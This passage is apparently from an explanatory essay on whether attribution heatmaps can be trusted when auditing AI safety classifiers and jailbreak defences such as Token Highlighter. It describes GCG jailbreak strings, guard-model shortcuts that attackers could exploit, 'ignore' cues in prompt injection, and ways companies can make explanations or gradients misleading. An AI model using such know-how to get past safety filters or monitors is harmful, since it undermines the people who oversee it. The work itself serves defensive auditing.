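Hu and colleagues also recommend their highlights as explanations for users and developers, and IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* lets people use the method to inspect jailbreak prompts. Whether the defence's success supports this use depends on what else could have caused that success.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 attention heads that an existing method had linked to truthfulness. Editing these heads made a chat model more truthful, and the same kind of edit to random heads worked much less well. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often did just as well, so a successful edit was no evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also reports that the places a localisation method identified did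 not predict where editing would work best.

Token Highlighter's result on Vicuna is better evidence than an optimised edit would be, because every selected token gets the same fixed treatment. The comparison with random tokens therefore isolates the effect of which tokens were chosen, as in a removal test with a proper control. It shows that the selected quarter of tokens, as a group, mattered more to Vicuna's compliance than a random quarter, but not that each selected token mattered or that the ranking within the quarter is right.

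It also does not show that the tokens were specific to the jailbreak. A chat model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to a request that has become unintelligible. Token Highlighter lowered Vicuna's win rate on ordinary questions by 7.4 points, while random shrinking lowered it by 2.9, so the high-scoring tokens seem to matter for requests in general. The attack success rate also depends heavily on the amount of shrinking. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the selected embeddings by 0.5 instead of 0.3, 59.7% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded, a higher rate than with random tokens in the main comparison.

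The highlights gave mixed results. One of the attacks, GCG, appends an optimised string of odd tokens to a harmful request. In the examples Hu and colleagues examined, all the highlighted tokens fell within that string. But for ordinary questions and plainly harmful requests, the method highlighted words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and "?".

These scores may still faithfully explain the probability of an offer to help. Such an offer is a likely reply to anything phrased as a request, so the words that mark a request could affect its probability more than the topic does. But a moderator looking for what makes a prompt dangerous would see much the same highlights on a question about apple juice as on a request for help with credit card fraud.

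MTAG-Bench could test Token Highlighter's explanation separately from its defence. Researchers could compute Token Highlighter's scores on the benchmark's conversations and check whether passages that changed the outcome in replays score higher than control passages. They would not shrink the embeddings in this test, so the method could not succeed merely by making a request unreadable.

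## How a wrong explanation misleads an audit

A defence like Token Highlighter can block attacks even if its word scores are poor explanations. But an auditor who judges a safety classifier by its word scores needs those scores to be faithful, because unfaithful scores can lead to a wrong decision about the classifier. That risk depends partly on what else the auditor can see.

### Who audits safety classifiers and what they can see

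Outside researchers who test commercial moderation services often see only verdicts, though some services also return a score. Anyone can download the weights of open guard models such as Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, but their training data is unpublished. Usually only the developer's staff and approved auditors can see everything.

| What the auditor has | Gradient attributions | Insertion tests | Counts of cues in the training data |
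|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | No | Yes, by counting changed verdicts | No |
| Verdicts and scores | No | Yes, including effects too small to change a verdict | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights and training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LIME and SHAP need no gradients, so they work at every level, though less precisely when the classifier returns only verdicts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which is in force (EUR-Lex, 2026), regulates automated moderation and requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. According to an unofficial copy, Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, Article 17 requires a provider that restricts someone's content to state the facts it relied on and, where applicable, its use of automated means. Article 15 in the same copy requires reports on automated moderation that include indicators of its accuracy, its possible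 error rate and any safeguards.

Neither article asks for feature attributions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes statements of reasons as a way to help users understand and challenge decisions. But a platform can give its grounds and disclose that software detected a comment without identifying the words that caused the software to flag it. *Automated Transparency* (2024) examined the public database to which platforms submit these statements and found some gains in transparency but problems with compliance.

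The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the audit rules. A platform must hire an auditor of its choice at least once a year. It should avoid firms that also sell it other services, such as testing its moderation systems. It must give the auditor access to all necessary data and to its IT systems, test environments and staff, and explain the relevant algorithms. The auditor designs the methods without influence from the platform. For algorithmic systems, these methods should include tests, such as reproducing the platform's accuracy figures or trying adversarial inputs.

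The rules on access, evidence and testing don't mention feature attributions either. An auditor may use them, but no platform has to supply them. The Commission has separate powers to demand access to algorithms and explanations of them, and to appoint its own experts, according to the act's recitals (Council of the European Union, 2022).

These audits cover a guard model only if it belongs to a service that the EU has designated as a very large platform or search engine. The rules mention chat functions based on large language models. The rules may change, since the Commission began collecting evidence for an evaluation of the act on 4 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

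### Three wrong decisions

An auditor may approve a safety filter that relies on a shortcut. Suppose a guard model labels harmful answers as safe when they contain a refusal. Heatmaps of the harmful answers it caught may highlight only the harmful instructions, because none of those answers contains such a refusal. The auditor approves the model, and attackers can keep exploiting the shortcut. The heatmaps may also discourage further checks. The European Commission's rules require auditors to test a platform's compliance directly when they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary, and a reassuring heatmap may remove those doubts.

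An auditor may also wrongly criticise a sound filter. A heatmap may highlight "ignore" in a prompt injection because the word is part of the attack, or because the attribution method tends to give unusual words high scores. If the auditor wrongly concludes that the filter is matching keywords, the developer may weaken it to fix a fault it doesn't have. Deleting group names made Kennedy and colleagues' classifier miss more hate speech, but it also reduced false positives. The same change would have made a sound classifier miss more hate speech without that benefit.

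A heatmap that shows only part of what a classifier relies on can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a prompt-injection detector wrongly flags 200 harmless prompts, 60 because they contain "ignore" and 140 because they are in JSON format. The heatmaps highlight "ignore" but spread the effect of the format thinly over brackets and quotation marks. The developer adds harmless prompts with "ignore" to the training data, which fixes 60 errors and leaves 140. If the developer tests the repair only on plain sentences with "ignore", it will seem to have worked completely. Shire and Kim's retraining, which didn't involve heatmaps, also looked successful only on prompts like the new training examples.

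### How much a clean map should reassure an auditor

An illustrative calculation shows how little a weak test can change. Suppose 30% of filters have a shortcut, and heatmaps look clean for 40% of those filters and 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 filters, the numbers would be:

| | Clean map | Suspicious map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| No shortcut | 420 | 280 | 700 |
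| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Of the 540 filters with clean maps, 120 have a shortcut, so a clean map lowers the probability of a shortcut only from 30% to about 22%. A suspicious map raises it to 39% (180 of 460), so if an auditor rejected every filter with a suspicious map, 61% of those rejections would be wrong.

The European Commission requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which it defines as high but not absolute. If an audit depended on there being no shortcuts, a 22% chance of having missed one would hardly meet that standard.

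A second clean map from another attribution method would lower the probability from 22% to 16% if the two methods made independent mistakes, but their mistakes often aren't independent. On BERT's planted shortcuts, for example, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed equally often. If the second method always produces a clean map when the first does, its map adds no information and the probability stays at 22%.

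A good insertion test can be much better at detecting a specific shortcut. Suppose 30% of guard models have the refusal shortcut, and a test that adds refusals detects it in 90% of those models while wrongly reporting it in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 30 with the shortcut and 665 without it would pass, so a pass would lower the probability that a model has the shortcut from 30% to about 4%. A pass would not be evidence about any other shortcut.

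### How people use heatmaps

The calculation assumes that every auditor would agree on whether a map looks "clean" or "suspicious". In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested how people use these maps. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the classifier's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives median ratings for three of the five classifiers.

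| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants' median rating was the same for the normal classifier and the one that used the image background as a shortcut. The other two methods helped more, but some participants still recommended the shortcut classifier. For each method, most participants noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected.

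People rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They also judged the classifier by its predictions when part of the network had random weights and when the photographs showed breeds it had never learned. Shortcuts are the hardest faults to detect from predictions, because a classifier with a shortcut can do very well on ordinary test data.

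The maps may not have been the problem. In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small network on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. All the attribution methods they tested gave weight to the background, which the network did use. An auditor can therefore have an informative map and still not know how to act on it.

They warn that participants may have relied on predictions because dog breeds are easy to check, and that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar task. Text moderation includes both easy and unfamiliar cases. An English-speaking auditor can easily see that a filter was wrong to block a question about a Python process, but may have to rely more on the heatmap when the text contains slang or is in another language.

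### Choosing between maps that disagree

Many professionals compare several attribution methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most of them considered methods to disagree when they put different features at the top, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

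The researchers turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = number of shared features in the two top-k lists / k

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists. Suppose one method's top four words for "How do I kill a Python process?" are "kill", "Python", "process" and "How", and another's are "kill", "process", "do" and "I". The lists share two of the four words, so feature agreement is 0.5. Only "kill" has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25.

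Krishna and colleagues computed both measures for an LSTM that sorts news sentences into four topics. They compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence length, so two random rankings would share about a quarter of their top words. The plain gradient and gradient×input had a feature agreement of 0.61, but rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The exact numbers may not carry over to guard models, but methods also disagreed on BERT in the film review example, where they gave "eastwood" conflicting scores.

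In a second study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they could choose one or say it depended. They chose KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient×input in 7.0%.

Their reasons had little to do with evidence about the model. In 33% of cases, they cited a method's theory, its stability or how recently it was published. In 32%, they chose by plausibility, preferring the explanation that matched their intuition. In another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

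The paper also reports that 12 of 14 people (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements in their own work or had no way to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The group is too small to represent the profession, but the responses show that experience with these tools doesn't guarantee a sound way to choose between them.

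A disagreement between two attribution maps doesn't prove that either is wrong, because the methods measure different things. An auditor can avoid some confusion by first deciding which change to the input text matters, such as replacing a group's name, and then testing that change on the classifier.

### When the company has a reason to hide a fault

People may fool themselves by choosing the attribution map that looks right, and a company that wants to pass an audit may choose it deliberately. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations can't hold a company to account when its interests conflict with those of the person who receives the explanation.

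Their argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Every method therefore depends on choices, and a company can make them in its own favour without falsifying anything. It can choose the attribution method and its settings, the model, and the reference data that the method compares an input with.

Bordt and colleagues show this on tables of personal and medical data. In one example, two models for predicting diabetes agreed on 94% of cases but could have different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. In another, changing only the reference data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. In a third, which resembles the label randomization test, the SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels.

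They didn't test text, but the same freedom to choose a baseline exists there. Suppose a filter flags harmless comments because they mention Muslims. The company could explain the filter's verdicts using Integrated Gradients with a baseline that keeps the word "Muslims" and makes everything else neutral. Because the word is the same in the comment and the baseline, it would score exactly zero, however much the filter relies on it. The company could defend this baseline as a natural way to find out what else in the comment mattered.

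Bordt and colleagues consider an examiner who wants to check a company's explanations. At a minimum, the examiner must be able to run the model on inputs of their choice. With that access, the examiner can also test the model's decisions directly, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless".

That conclusion is right about explanations that the company supplies, but too strong for attributions that the auditor computes. An auditor with the weights can choose the method and the baseline, which takes most of the choices away from the company. The auditor can then use the scores as a shortlist of words to test, even if they don't show the true reason for a verdict. This helps most when the auditor doesn't already suspect a particular cue.

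Bordt and colleagues accept that attributions are useful when everyone involved wants to find the faults, as in debugging. This is often true of a company examining its own guard model before release, although a team with a deadline may prefer an attribution map that shows no faults.

But the company still controls how the model is trained. Wang and colleagues showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) that a developer can make a text classifier's gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions. Insertion tests don't use gradients, so they remain valid for such a classifier.

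*ExpProof* (2025) proposes a method for companies that want to keep their weights secret. The company cryptographically commits to one model, so it can't use a different model for some inputs. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it computed the explanation correctly with an agreed method but doesn't reveal the model. This would stop a company from inventing explanations or picking a new method for each case, but it wouldn't make the agreed method faithful.

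### What an auditor can ask for

Auditors should ask for insertion tests with controls and choose the texts and cues themselves. To test for the refusal shortcut, they could repeat Feng and colleagues' test, which compared adding refusals with adding other sentences. The European Commission's rules support this approach by requiring representative samples, chosen without interference from the platform, and calling for attention to groups such as minors and minorities where appropriate.

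An insertion test that finds no effect gives an upper limit on how often the cue changes verdicts, which a clean heatmap does not. If inserting a refusal changes none of the verdicts on 300 randomly chosen harmful answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 1% of verdicts on similar answers, because a true rate of 1% would produce no changes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The limit applies only to the cue and the kind of text tested.

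If the company lets the auditor test only a copy of the filter in a test environment, the auditor should also send a sample of the same texts to the live service and check that the verdicts match. Under the EU rules, misstatements include intentional and accidental errors in a test environment.

Counts from the training data can help an auditor choose which cues to insert. For each suspected cue, the auditor needs the number of harmful and harmless examples with and without it, as in Feng and colleagues' table of refusals. A company that won't release its data could run the auditor's counting program and return only the totals. The auditor would have to trust those totals, but could check the most suspicious ones with insertion tests.

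A company or auditor that wants to use heatmaps as evidence should first show that the method finds a planted cue in a copy of the same model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that success on data with known answers doesn't necessarily carry over to other data. The planted-shortcut tests also showed that a method can do very well on one architecture and badly on another.

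Chaszczewicz adds that a good score on a technical measure isn't enough if people judge heatmaps by eye. A blind trial would test the method and its readers together. The auditor's colleagues could fine-tune 20 copies of the guard model, planting a different cue in each of 10 and training the other 10 in the same way without one. The auditor would then look at the heatmaps without knowing which copies had a planted cue, and say which copies looked suspicious and why.

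The results would replace the invented rates in the calculation above with measured ones, although 20 copies would give only rough estimates. If the auditor judged the maps clean for four of the copies with a planted cue and six of the copies without one, a clean map would be as weak a piece of evidence as in that example. A suspicious map of a copy without a planted cue might be correct, because the original model could have its own shortcuts. Inserting the word that the auditor named into other texts would show whether the model relies on it. The trial should also include cues such as a combination of several words or a writing style.
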